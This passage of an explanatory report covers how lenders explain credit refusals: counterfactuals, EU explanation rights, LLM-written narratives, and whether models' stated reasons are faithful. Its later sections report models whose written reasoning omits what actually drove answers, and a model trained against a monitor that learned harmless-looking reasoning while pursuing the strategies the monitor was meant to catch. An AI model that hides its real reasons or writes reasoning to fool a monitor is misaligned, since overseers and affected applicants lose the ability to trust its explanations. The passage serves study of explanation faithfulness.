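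*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) traces the difference between the two kinds of explanation to their purposes. Principal reasons justify a decision to the person it affects, while counterfactuals help her get a better decision next time, and an applicant might reasonably want both.

Singh and colleagues think lenders should go further and recommend an action to the applicant. They call this recommendation a directive explanation, and they treat choosing the action as a planning problem. The applicant's current record is the starting point, an approved record is the goal, and each possible action has a cost and some chance of success.

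To find out whether people like such advice, the researchers trained a model on real loan data and wrote 15 scenarios, nine refusals and six approvals. In one, the model refuses Evan a loan of $12,500 because he earns $30,000 and would have needed to earn more than $42,000. Online workers played the loan officer and ranked three explanations for the customer. The first gave only the counterfactual, the second added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general one, such as reducing total debt. The researchers padded the first with background so that length would not affect the ranking. They kept the responses of 54 of the 70 participants, those whose comments showed that they were paying attention.

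The version with a specific action came first in 49 percent of the 810 rankings, the general one in 26 percent and the plain counterfactual in 25 percent. The plain version came last in 52 percent. Preferences varied by scenario. The plain version did comparatively well for Evan, because several participants found it condescending to tell him to get a promotion or a second job. It also did well in three scenarios where the model had approved the loan.

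These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they show only what people would choose to send. The participants had not been refused anything themselves, and nobody followed the advice to see if it worked. The researchers took the actions from financial advice websites. They could use their model to confirm that a higher income would have got Evan the loan, but not that a second job would bring in another $12,000 a year.

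### When good advice fails

To change a feature, an applicant has to take some action, which may be out of her reach or may affect other features. Suppose she has credit limits of $10,000 and owes $8,800. To get her debt below 10 percent of her limits, she would have to pay off more than $7,800, and she may have applied for the loan because she doesn't have that much money. She could instead take out a loan elsewhere to clear her cards. But if the new lender's enquiry lowered her score by 5 points, she would reach only 190, and the bank would refuse her again.

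Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem with jobs. Someone who learns that a higher income would have got him a loan may move to a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment. If the model also scores length of employment, he may still be refused, and the lender may never have mentioned that it counted. If he stays and waits for a raise, his length of employment grows along with his income, so he needs a smaller raise than the lender stated. Karimi and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues also summarise, respond by searching for the easiest action rather than the nearest set of features, using a causal model of how each action affects the features. The drawback is that someone has to build an accurate causal model.

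Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent, and they defended this partly on the grounds that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. The defence is good for that purpose. If the applicant really uses 8 percent of her credit limits and the bank recorded 88, correcting the record immediately changes that feature and no others. The assumption is much weaker when she has to change her actual circumstances.

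Such an explanation can also go out of date. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and the nearest approved application usually only just reaches the pass mark. If the bank raised its pass mark from 195 to 200 while the applicant was paying down her cards, it would refuse her even though she had done exactly what it described.

Partial progress may not help either. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. Someone who aimed for the favoured range and waited too long would lose the benefit. Many lenders could avoid this by requiring that a model's score never fall as a feature moves in the recommended direction.

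The hardest objection to resolve is that the lender chooses which changes to mention. Every change in the table above would have led to approval, so the bank could truthfully mention any of them. A bank that sells debt consolidation loans would have a motive to mention credit use. Barocas and colleagues also point out that a loan comes with an interest rate, so the lender must decide which outcome to explain. It could tell the applicant how to qualify for a loan at a high rate but not how to get a lower one. It could also conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race by mentioning only features that are easy to change.

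### How lenders could make the advice more reliable

The problem of retraining has a fairly simple remedy. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so the lender would have to approve anyone who made the stated change, even if it had since updated its model. The lender might then have to make loans it now considers too risky, but a time limit would make this less of a problem. The bank could promise to approve her if she gets below 10 percent within six months and nothing else in her record gets worse. The last condition also warns her about side effects.

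A lender could also offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, since she knows better than the lender whether she can pay off $7,800 or would rather wait for her enquiries to lapse. Other researchers propose asking applicants which changes they can't or won't make. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, goes further with an interactive simulator that lets people explore how various changes would affect their credit score.

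All of these disclose more about the model. Barocas and colleagues warn that someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model, which makes lenders reluctant. The worry is realistic for the bank's four-factor scorecard, because a patient user of a simulator could recover every range and its points. A letter listing three alternatives would reveal far less and give the applicant most of the benefit.

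A lender that gives applicants more answers still chooses which ones to offer. Barocas and colleagues therefore want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients. Disclosing the method would cost the lender little and would let a regulator rerun the search. A fiduciary duty would address the conflict of interest more directly, but it is a lot to ask of a company that makes money by lending to the applicant.

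Supporters of this view also call for research on what people do after receiving such explanations. Records of refused applicants who later got loans would show which changes people manage to make. Neither a distance formula nor a ranking by online workers can establish this.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions that are fully automated and affect them significantly, including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals partly as something lenders could provide anyway. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the right exists.

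The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna then had to decide what else Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. The court's expert wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of other people's scores to check hers against.

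The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. If her real profile differed from the result that the company had described to her, the company must explain the difference.

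The court also addressed counterfactuals, though it did not use the word. It wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is the strongest legal support the approach has received, but it only permits a national court to accept such an explanation and does not require companies to give one. A single sentence about credit use might still fall short, since it wouldn't tell the hypothetical applicant that the bank had also used her late payments. A European bank would be safer listing the data it used and then giving two or three changes that would have led to approval.

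Trade secrecy is no longer a complete defence against disclosure. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a member state may not decide such cases in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a significant decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, not the developer. Systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application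 dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Because the right concerns the system's role in a decision, it could help applicants whose loan officer considered a score but made the final choice. The GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover those applicants.

Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. None of the exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, covers it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A refused borrower therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 before then. Even from that date, the act will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design later changes significantly, so a bank that introduces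 a scorecard in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could avoid the duty for years.

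## The view that a language model should turn the figures into an account

Reason codes and counterfactuals fit in a template, but supporters of narratives think that applicants need connected prose and that a language model can write it for each of them at little cost. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* that attributions are often too technical for people to understand or act on. A credit model can have dozens of features, and an applicant who has never heard of Shapley values can't do much with an attribution of −25, let alone with forty such numbers.

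A list of reasons is easier to read, but it doesn't show how the reasons fit together. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) separates descriptions, which list features and their effects, from narratives, which connect them. In one example, a 22-year-old woman who rents her home wants to borrow 3,632 euros, and a model rates her a good risk. The description gives five features with their SHAP values. The narrative explains that the size of the loan counted against her, but her age, her renting and two smaller factors together outweighed it.

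The hypothetical applicant could benefit from similar help. She can't tell from a list of the three main reasons for the decision that matching the average on two of them would not have been enough, but one sentence of prose can explain this. A template could also include that sentence, but someone at the bank would have to foresee the need for it.

### From a score to a paragraph

The bank scores the application, computes the attributions and keeps the ones for the few factors that mattered most. Software then puts these figures into a prompt, the text that instructs a language model, and the language model writes the narrative.

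Martens and colleagues call their version SHAPstories. Their prompt describes the data, explains what a SHAP value is, and gives GPT-4 the prediction and a table of feature values and attributions. They ask for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covers only the most important features and ends with a summary. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, added the average value of each feature, so that the text could compare a person with others.

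A shortened prompt for the hypothetical applicant might look like this. The average feature values are invented, like the rest of her case.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | A bank's scorecard gave this applicant 135 points. The pass mark is 195, so the bank refused the loan. Write a short account of why. |
| Data | The scorecard adds up points for several factors. More points mean a lower risk. |
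| Meaning of the attributions | Each attribution is her points minus the average points of applicants who just passed. A negative number counted against her. |
| Figures | Credit in use: 88 percent, average 41 percent, attribution −25. Length of credit history: 3 years, average 6 years, attribution −20. Recent enquiries: 3, average 1, attribution −15. |
| Style | Address the applicant in connected prose. Take the factors in order of importance. Do not print the attributions. Suggest what she could do next. Be kind. Use at most 150 words. |

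A language model might respond with the following narrative. The italics mark everything that goes beyond the figures.

> We could not approve your loan because your application scored 135 points and needed 195. The biggest reason was your use of credit. You are using 88 percent of your credit limits, compared with an average of 41 percent among applicants who narrowly passed, *which suggests that your budget is already stretched*. Your credit history, at 3 years, is also shorter than their average of 6, *so we have less evidence of how you handle debt*. You have had 3 recent enquiries, against an average of 1, *perhaps because other lenders turned you down*. *None of this means that you are bad with money. If you pay down your cards and avoid new applications for a few months, you should have a much better chance next time.*

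### Causes, comfort and advice

The additions make up 58 of the 127 words, and three of them offer causes. The scorecard has no basis for "your budget is already stretched", because it counts her credit use but has no information about her budget, and she may well pay off her cards every month. A US bank that sent her this sentence would be taking a legal risk, since she could read it as one of the reasons for the refusal when the bank never scored her budget.

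Language models add causes partly because researchers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompted their models to suggest briefly why each feature might have had its effect. They call these suggestions assumptions and note that nobody can check them against the SHAP values. When Martens and colleagues surveyed data scientists about SHAPstories, five objected to such assumptions, and one complained that the text was "postulating beyond the facts".

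The same team's work on photographs shows that an invented cause can be convincing. An image classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed its answer. When GPT-4 was given this fact, it wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Without it, GPT-4 attributed the mistake to the lighthouse's long shape, which sounds just as plausible. Blurring the cloud showed that it affected the classifier's answer, but not why.

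The sentence of comfort is probably harmless, though the bank doesn't know whether she is bad with money. The advice is more of a problem. If she cut her credit use to 29 percent and her three enquiries were still on record, she would score 175 and the bank would refuse her again. The language model couldn't have calculated this, because the prompt contains only the points for her own values. A bank that wants to give advice should first work out a change that would have led to approval, as in a counterfactual explanation, and put that in the prompt.

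A narrative can get all its figures right and still give unreliable advice. Van den Bulck and colleagues print one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a refused borrower. Every value, direction and ranking in it is correct, but it suggests a smaller loan even though the prompt gave no attribution for loan size. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family who were refused public housing both because of their assets and because they owned a suitable home. A language model mentioned only the assets, so if the family had reduced those and reapplied, the agency would have refused them again. Eligibility rules are stricter than a credit score, but a loan applicant who falls short on several factors is in a similar position.

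Another difficulty is with the connections between factors, which are the main attraction of a narrative. Because the attributions add up, they support a statement that one factor outweighed another. But they don't show whether two factors worked together, as high credit use and a short history did in the example from Shanklin and colleagues. If a language model joins two factors with "because" or "as a result", the attributions don't support that link. The bank could solve this by entering such a pair as a single factor.

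Cedro and Martens nevertheless want narratives to contain more of this language. They propose four rules for prompts: a continuous story with linking words, explicit causes and effects, fluent sentences that don't read like a list, and a varied vocabulary with active verbs. They measure causation by counting occurrences of 19 phrases such as "due to" and "therefore", so a text can score well even if the causes it gives are wrong. Varied vocabulary is a doubtful goal for a refusal letter, because the applicant may think she has three problems if the bank calls the same factor "credit in use", "borrowing level" and "reliance on cards".

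### Training smaller models on experts' explanations

Before language models could turn figures into an account from instructions alone, researchers trained smaller ones on examples. For *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei had eight computer science experts write 700 summaries of attribution charts. The researchers checked each summary and kept the 469 that were accurate and answered their set questions. A third of the experts' summaries failed the check, which matters when comparing language models with people.

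The researchers used 328 of the summaries to train two language models, T5 and BART, and held back the rest for testing. In the training texts, placeholders such as F4 and C2 stood for the names of features and outcomes, and software restored the real names afterwards. The researchers shuffled the placeholders ten times to turn the 328 examples into 3,280. The trained models wrote fluent and largely accurate text, and made fewer errors when trained on the larger set.

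The placeholders were meant to help the models apply what they learned from one dataset to another, but they also prevent a language model from assuming that late payments counted against someone, because it is given only "F4". For the same reason, it can't explain why late payments matter, so its prose is rather dull.

### A writer and a grader

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, use GPT-4o for both parts of their system: Narrator, which writes narratives, and a second part that grades them. Narrator gets the most important features with their values and SHAP values, a note on how to read them, and a few sample narratives whose style it should copy. A bank using the system would write about five samples itself.

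The other part, Grader, compares each narrative with the figures. It gives 1 for accuracy if everything in the text is correct and 0 if not. For completeness it gives 2 if the text covers every feature with its value and direction, 1 if some values or directions are missing, and 0 if a whole feature is missing. Fluency, from 0 to 4, measures how closely the style matches the samples. Conciseness needs no language model. For a text of *L* words about *F* features, with an allowance of *m* words per feature, the grade is

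$$\text{conciseness}=\begin{cases}4 & L\le Fm\\[2pt] 4\left(2-\dfrac{L}{Fm}\right) & Fm<L<2Fm\\[2pt] 0 & L\ge 2Fm\end{cases}$$

With an allowance of 30 words per factor, the applicant's narrative would score 2.4 out of 4. Without the additions, it would be 69 words long and get full marks.

The researchers tried several combinations of sample narratives on nine sets of explanations about house prices, mushrooms, students and computer files. The table gives some of the average grades, all converted to a scale from 0 to 4.

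| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One written by hand | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Five written by hand | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One written by hand, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Samples improved the style but made the text less accurate. The last combination lost the least accuracy, probably because Narrator had generated the extra samples and the researchers used only those with perfect grades for accuracy and completeness. Instructions about style seem to have a similar effect. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* reports that errors became more likely as the team added style guidelines. The team observed this while building the system and did not measure it in the published experiments.

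Grader's reliability is uncertain. Its accuracy grades matched people's on 48 of 50 test narratives, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it did well on those same 50. It also gave zero for accuracy to every narrative in one set about computer files, possibly because the texts used words like "larger" and Grader had no averages to check them against. Zytek and colleagues sensibly plan to withhold a narrative that gets a bad grade and show the user a chart instead. A bank could send its ordinary template in that case. Other systems, such as the one in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), return the errors to the writer for correction.

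### Choices in the prompt

Researchers usually include three or four factors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues allow four factors and ten sentences, and Van den Bulck and colleagues allow three factors and 250 words. Both teams choose the factors with the largest attributions in either direction, which is a poor rule for explaining a refusal. In one of Van den Bulck's datasets, a model assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted chance of failing was at least 10 percent. For a third of these students, the three largest attributions were all favourable. Two of the language models then described favourable factors as unfavourable, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". A bank can largely avoid this by including only factors that counted against the applicant. It should still check that they all appear in the text, since a credit narrative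 in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) omits the loan amount, which had by far the largest attribution.

The prompt must also explain what a plus or minus sign means. In Cedro and Martens's example of the 22-year-old, a positive SHAP value pushes towards a bad rating. All three explanations of her case used the same attributions. One, from a fixed template, gave the prediction as good risk and described the loan amount as having "a positive influence on the prediction", so a reader would think the amount had helped her. GPT-4.1, working from one prompt, wrongly wrote that her youth made her a higher risk. When the researchers added their four rules to that prompt, it got her age right but still wrongly counted her renting against her.

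If the prompt includes average feature values, they should come from the same group as the attributions. Otherwise, the narrative may give credit use as the main reason while the numbers beside it make the applicant's credit history look worse than her credit use. The bank should leave features it doesn't want to discuss out of the prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave the language models every feature value, so the loan amount appeared in the advice mentioned above.

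Personal attributes such as race and sex are best left out as well. The same researchers compared narratives written with and without these attributes, which the predictive models had never used. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the race of rejected law school applicants, it added a disclaimer to 38 percent of the narratives for non-white applicants and 12 percent of those for white applicants, saying that race and gender had played no role. The disclaimer was true, but it took up space. Narratives that contained it mentioned 11 percent of the features outside the top three, compared with 24 percent for the others. GPT-4o mini told some students that their poor health had hurt their chances, despite being told in the prompt that the predictive model ignored health. Withholding the attributes removed nearly all of these passages. Errors about other features remained, and they affected some groups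 more than others because the groups had different records.

A bank that uses an outside provider's language model also has to send the provider part of each applicant's record. The bank could instead run a small model on its own computers, but the small models in this study made many more mistakes. A large model with public weights, which a bank could also run itself, made fewer mistakes than the small models but more than the outside providers' models.

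The right length and tone depend on the reader. A loan officer may want the points, while an applicant probably wants the reasons and what to do about them. Given Zytek's experience with style rules, it seems wise to ask the model for a plain, polite tone and little else.

A language model can produce different text from the same figures each time it runs. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. This reduces the variation but doesn't guarantee identical results. Martens and colleagues took the first response each time. A bank therefore can't promise that two applicants with the same points will get the same explanation, as it can with a fixed list. It should keep every letter it sends, because it may not be able to generate the text again if an applicant sues four years later.

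### Letting the language model only rephrase

Many of these problems are smaller when the language model has less to decide. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) distinguishes between using the model as a translator, which works from a given ranking of features, and as an autonomous explainer, which has to infer the ranking. Hybrid designs use the language model only as a translator. A rule picks the principal reasons, the bank supplies an approved sentence for each, and the language model joins these sentences into a paragraph.

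A Brazilian prototype for retail credit shows that telling a language model to behave like a translator isn't enough. Simonae, Marcon and Casanova, in *Bridging AI and Ethics*, gave the prototype three safeguards. The language model must not infer values missing from its input. It receives only features that matter to the credit model's performance. A factor may appear only if SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, agree on the direction of its effect. The researchers then tested the system on ten invented applicants.

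One narrative gave "extended unemployment" as the reason for refusing an applicant who had a job, apparently because the language model misread the feature for time in the latest job. Another suggested "reducing employment duration below 75 months", which would require leaving the job. A third stated that an applicant's salary had helped according to SHAP and hurt according to LIME, a conflict that the last safeguard should have caught. The designers had put their rules in the prompt and the preceding steps, and apparently nothing checked the finished text.

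A stricter hybrid would use the placeholders from Burton and colleagues. The language model would write text with a marker for each reason and number, and software would then replace the markers with the approved wording and the applicant's data. The model could no longer misquote a figure, but it could still add a cause in the text between markers.

The safest option may be to generate the narratives before anyone applies. With four factors, there are only 40 ordered lists of one, two or three reasons. The bank could have a language model write a paragraph for each, with slots for the applicant's values, and a compliance officer could approve all 40. Applicants with the same reasons would then get the same wording. A bank with 40 factors would have 1,560 ordered pairs. At the 0.38 cents that Zytek and colleagues paid to write and grade one narrative, a paragraph for each pair would cost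 about $6, so the main expense would be the officer's time. There would also be 59,280 ordered lists of three reasons, which is too many to read. The result is a fixed list with better prose, and this is probably the best use of a language model for a notice that the law requires.

### Evidence from lenders

There is little public evidence on how lenders use such narratives. The credit studies in this section are experiments and prototypes, and none reports on letters that a lender sent to its own applicants. *White Box Finance*, by Azeez and Tontoye, compares GPT-4 narratives with rule-based explanations for loans, but it is also a research project. Three of the Antwerp studies, by Martens, Cedro, Van den Bulck and their colleagues, use the same 1,000 loan records from 1970s Germany, with amounts in Deutschmarks. These studies show what language models do with a table of attributions, but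 a bank would have to run its own trial to learn how often staff need to correct the drafts, or whether applicants who follow the advice get a loan.

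## The view that the deciding model should give its own reasons

When a scorecard makes the decision and a language model writes the letter explaining it, the language model receives only a few figures and may guess at the rest. Supporters of self-explanation would have one language model read the application, decide it and state the reasons, so that no second system has to turn the scorecard's numbers into prose.

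The reasons can also draw on more of the application. Cheng and colleagues point out that attribution methods usually need a table of defined features and don't naturally handle free text. Suppose the applicant had enclosed a letter explaining that she paid late while she was in hospital. The bank's scorecard has no way to use the letter. A language model could take it into account, and its explanation could include whether the letter made a difference. She could also ask the model follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a list of reason codes.

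The bank would have to let a language model make the decision, since a model asked to explain the scorecard's refusal would be explaining a decision it did not make. The bank would also need evidence that the model's explanation is true, because having the same model produce both the decision and the explanation does not guarantee this.

### Reasons before, after and alongside the decision

The earliest systems of this kind learned from text written by people. In 2016 Hendricks and colleagues built one that named the species of a bird in a photograph and wrote a sentence about the features that set the species apart. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues published human explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, used for the task of judging whether one sentence followed from the other. In one of their designs, a first component wrote an explanation and a second chose the answer from that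 explanation alone. But human examples mainly teach a model what people would say about a case, which may not be what the model used to decide.

Current language models can explain a decision without such examples. The simplest method is to ask for the decision first and the reasons afterwards. By then the reasons can't affect the decision, and the model may give whatever reasons usually justify a refusal.

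The other method, called chain of thought, has the model write out its reasoning before it decides. This text can influence the decision because it comes first. But unlike the second component in the 2018 design, the model still has the whole application as input when it decides, so details that aren't in the text may also affect the decision.

### How LEXMA learns to decide and explain

Cheng and colleagues' system, LEXMA, writes private reasoning, then an explanation for the reader, then "Approve" or "Deny". The researchers started with Qwen3-4B, a small language model with public weights, and trained it on US mortgage applications from 2024. Each application included a record of whether the lender had approved it, and a template turned its 41 features into text.

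In the first of three training stages, the model learned to imitate explanations and decisions that GPT-5 had written for 30,000 applications. If GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, the researchers asked it to diagnose its likely mistake and answer again. With only two possible decisions, this request revealed the lender's, so some of the training explanations are reasons GPT-5 gave for a decision just after reaching the opposite one. Such explanations were probably common, since GPT-5 disagreed with the lenders on about a third of the test applications.

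The second stage used 15,000 applications and rewarded correct decisions. The model wrote a group of *G* complete responses to the same application. Each response *j* earned a reward *r* of 1 if its decision matched the lender's and 0 if not, and the training signal was the difference from the group's average:

$$A_j=r_j-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}r_k$$

If six of eight responses were correct, each of those six would get 0.25 and each of the other two would get −0.75. Training then made the correct responses more likely, including the reasoning and explanation that came before the decision.

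The last stage used 1,000 applications and a separate set of parameters to adjust the wording for applicants. The bank can switch these parameters off for loan officers. An explanation earned one point for a reading level of eighth grade or below, and up to one more for politeness. The politeness score was proportional to the share of the text made up of polite phrases such as "thank you", and reached the full point when they made up a quarter of the text.

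| Model | Accuracy, prompt for loan officers | Accuracy, prompt for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| LEXMA | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, a boosted-tree model | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Lenders had approved about 75 percent of the applications, so a system that approved everyone would have beaten GPT-5. LEXMA does much better than that and comes close to XGBoost, despite being a small language model.

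Three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and online workers did so in 418 of 536. But the untrained model made far more wrong decisions, which may explain some of the preference. Neither group could tell whether the stated reasons were the ones the model had used.

The training doesn't ensure this. An explanation that gave the wrong factor would still earn the full reward for accuracy if the right decision followed it. One application printed in the paper includes the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood. If that figure influenced a refusal and the explanation mentioned only income, the training would not correct the omission.

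The two audiences may not get the same decision. Figures reported by Cheng and colleagues imply that the politeness training raised the model's approval rate from about 75 percent of applications to about 88 percent. Among applications that lenders had refused, the rate roughly doubled, from 30 to 60 percent. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the training left decisions essentially unchanged, because accuracy with the applicants' prompt fell only from 84.0 to 82.5 percent. The loan officers' version approves about 75 percent of applications, so more than one applicant in ten would receive a friendly approval while that version recommended refusal. The bank could prevent this by settling the decision first and having the applicants' version only reword the reasons, but applicants would then get their explanation from a second writer rather than from the model that made the decision.

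### Testing a stated reason by changing an input

One can check a self-explanation by changing an input, running the model again and seeing whether the decision moves.

| Result of changing the input | The explanation mentions the input | The explanation omits the input |
|---|---|---|
| The decision moves | The stated reason passes | The explanation left out something that mattered |
| The decision stays the same | The stated reason may be false | The omission passes |

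An unchanged decision is weak evidence that an input had no effect, because an input can matter without being decisive. On the bank's scorecard, removing all three of the applicant's recent enquiries would add 20 points to her score, but she would still be refused. Measuring the change in the probability of approval is a better test. With a language model, this usually takes many runs because its answers vary.

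The best-known early result came from Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often picked the answer in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this work, reports that the models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever answer they had picked.

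That test depends on a trick that a bank is unlikely to use on its own model. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed ordinary facts instead. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a man of 54 and a woman of 26 for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials, citing skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

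To turn this into a score, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as a patient's symptoms, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then measured how much the model's answers shifted. For a concept *C* with the value *c* in question *x*, and a set *V* of alternative values, the effect is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c'\in V}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

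Here *P(Y | x)* gives the probability of each answer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a change raised an applicant's chance of approval from 10 to 40 percent, the effect would be 0.31. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

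| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With only 30 questions per task, these scores are too uncertain to rank the models. GPT-4o's score of 0.56 could plausibly be as low as 0.24 or as high as 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. In a question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

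Matton and colleagues also found that safety training can affect a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, both GPT models declined to choose and cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, the models often chose one of the men, although the question was just as ambiguous. A lending model trained to avoid discrimination could similarly become more cautious when an application reveals sensitive information, then attribute the result to the applicant's finances.

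### Written reasoning as an explanation

Newer models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer seem to disclose more of what influenced them, but the rate depends heavily on the test. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added a suggested answer to questions and looked at cases where it affected the model's choice. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In a separate study with different hints, the rate was 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason this way.

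Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly relied on something like a memorised table for adding numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Similarly, a model asked why it refused someone a loan may describe how lenders usually assess credit, and that account would be hard to distinguish from a true one because it is so reasonable.

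They conclude that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring but can't serve as an explanation without further checks, which researchers often skip. The team had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7 percent had methods or safety arguments that depended on the reasoning being faithful. In law and finance, three of the 13 papers did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short text has to leave things out, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete but still faithful. They gave three small language models hints such as a professor's opinion. At least 80 percent of the explanations failed the usual test because they didn't mention the hint. But in many settings, replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed the model's answer in more than 20 percent of these failures,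 so the text had influenced those decisions.

They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it close to 90 percent of the time. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference. The 90 percent figure is weak reassurance, because a model that mentioned the hint only 13 percent of the time would reach 89 percent in 16 independent attempts.

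Researchers can fairly distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, but the distinction is less useful to a bank. The applicant receives one letter, and US law entitles her to all the principal reasons. A letter that omits the factor that mattered most does not meet that requirement, even if everything in it is true.

Training a model to write reasons that pass inspection could make matters worse. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that satisfied a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing the strategies the monitor was meant to catch. A bank would run a similar risk if it rewarded its model for explanations that its compliance officers approved of.

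Written reasoning may also be showing less of how models reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described this approach that month, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, as tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

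### Whether the reasons help predict other decisions

A true explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model refuses an applicant and its explanation cites credit use, a reader should be able to guess how it would treat someone with lower credit use but otherwise the same record.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the cases came from tables of data on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing, which makes them unusually close to credit decisions. A second language model saw a case and the first model's answer, then predicted its answer to a real case that differed in at most two features. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The researchers repeated this with five predicting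 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, and computed

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

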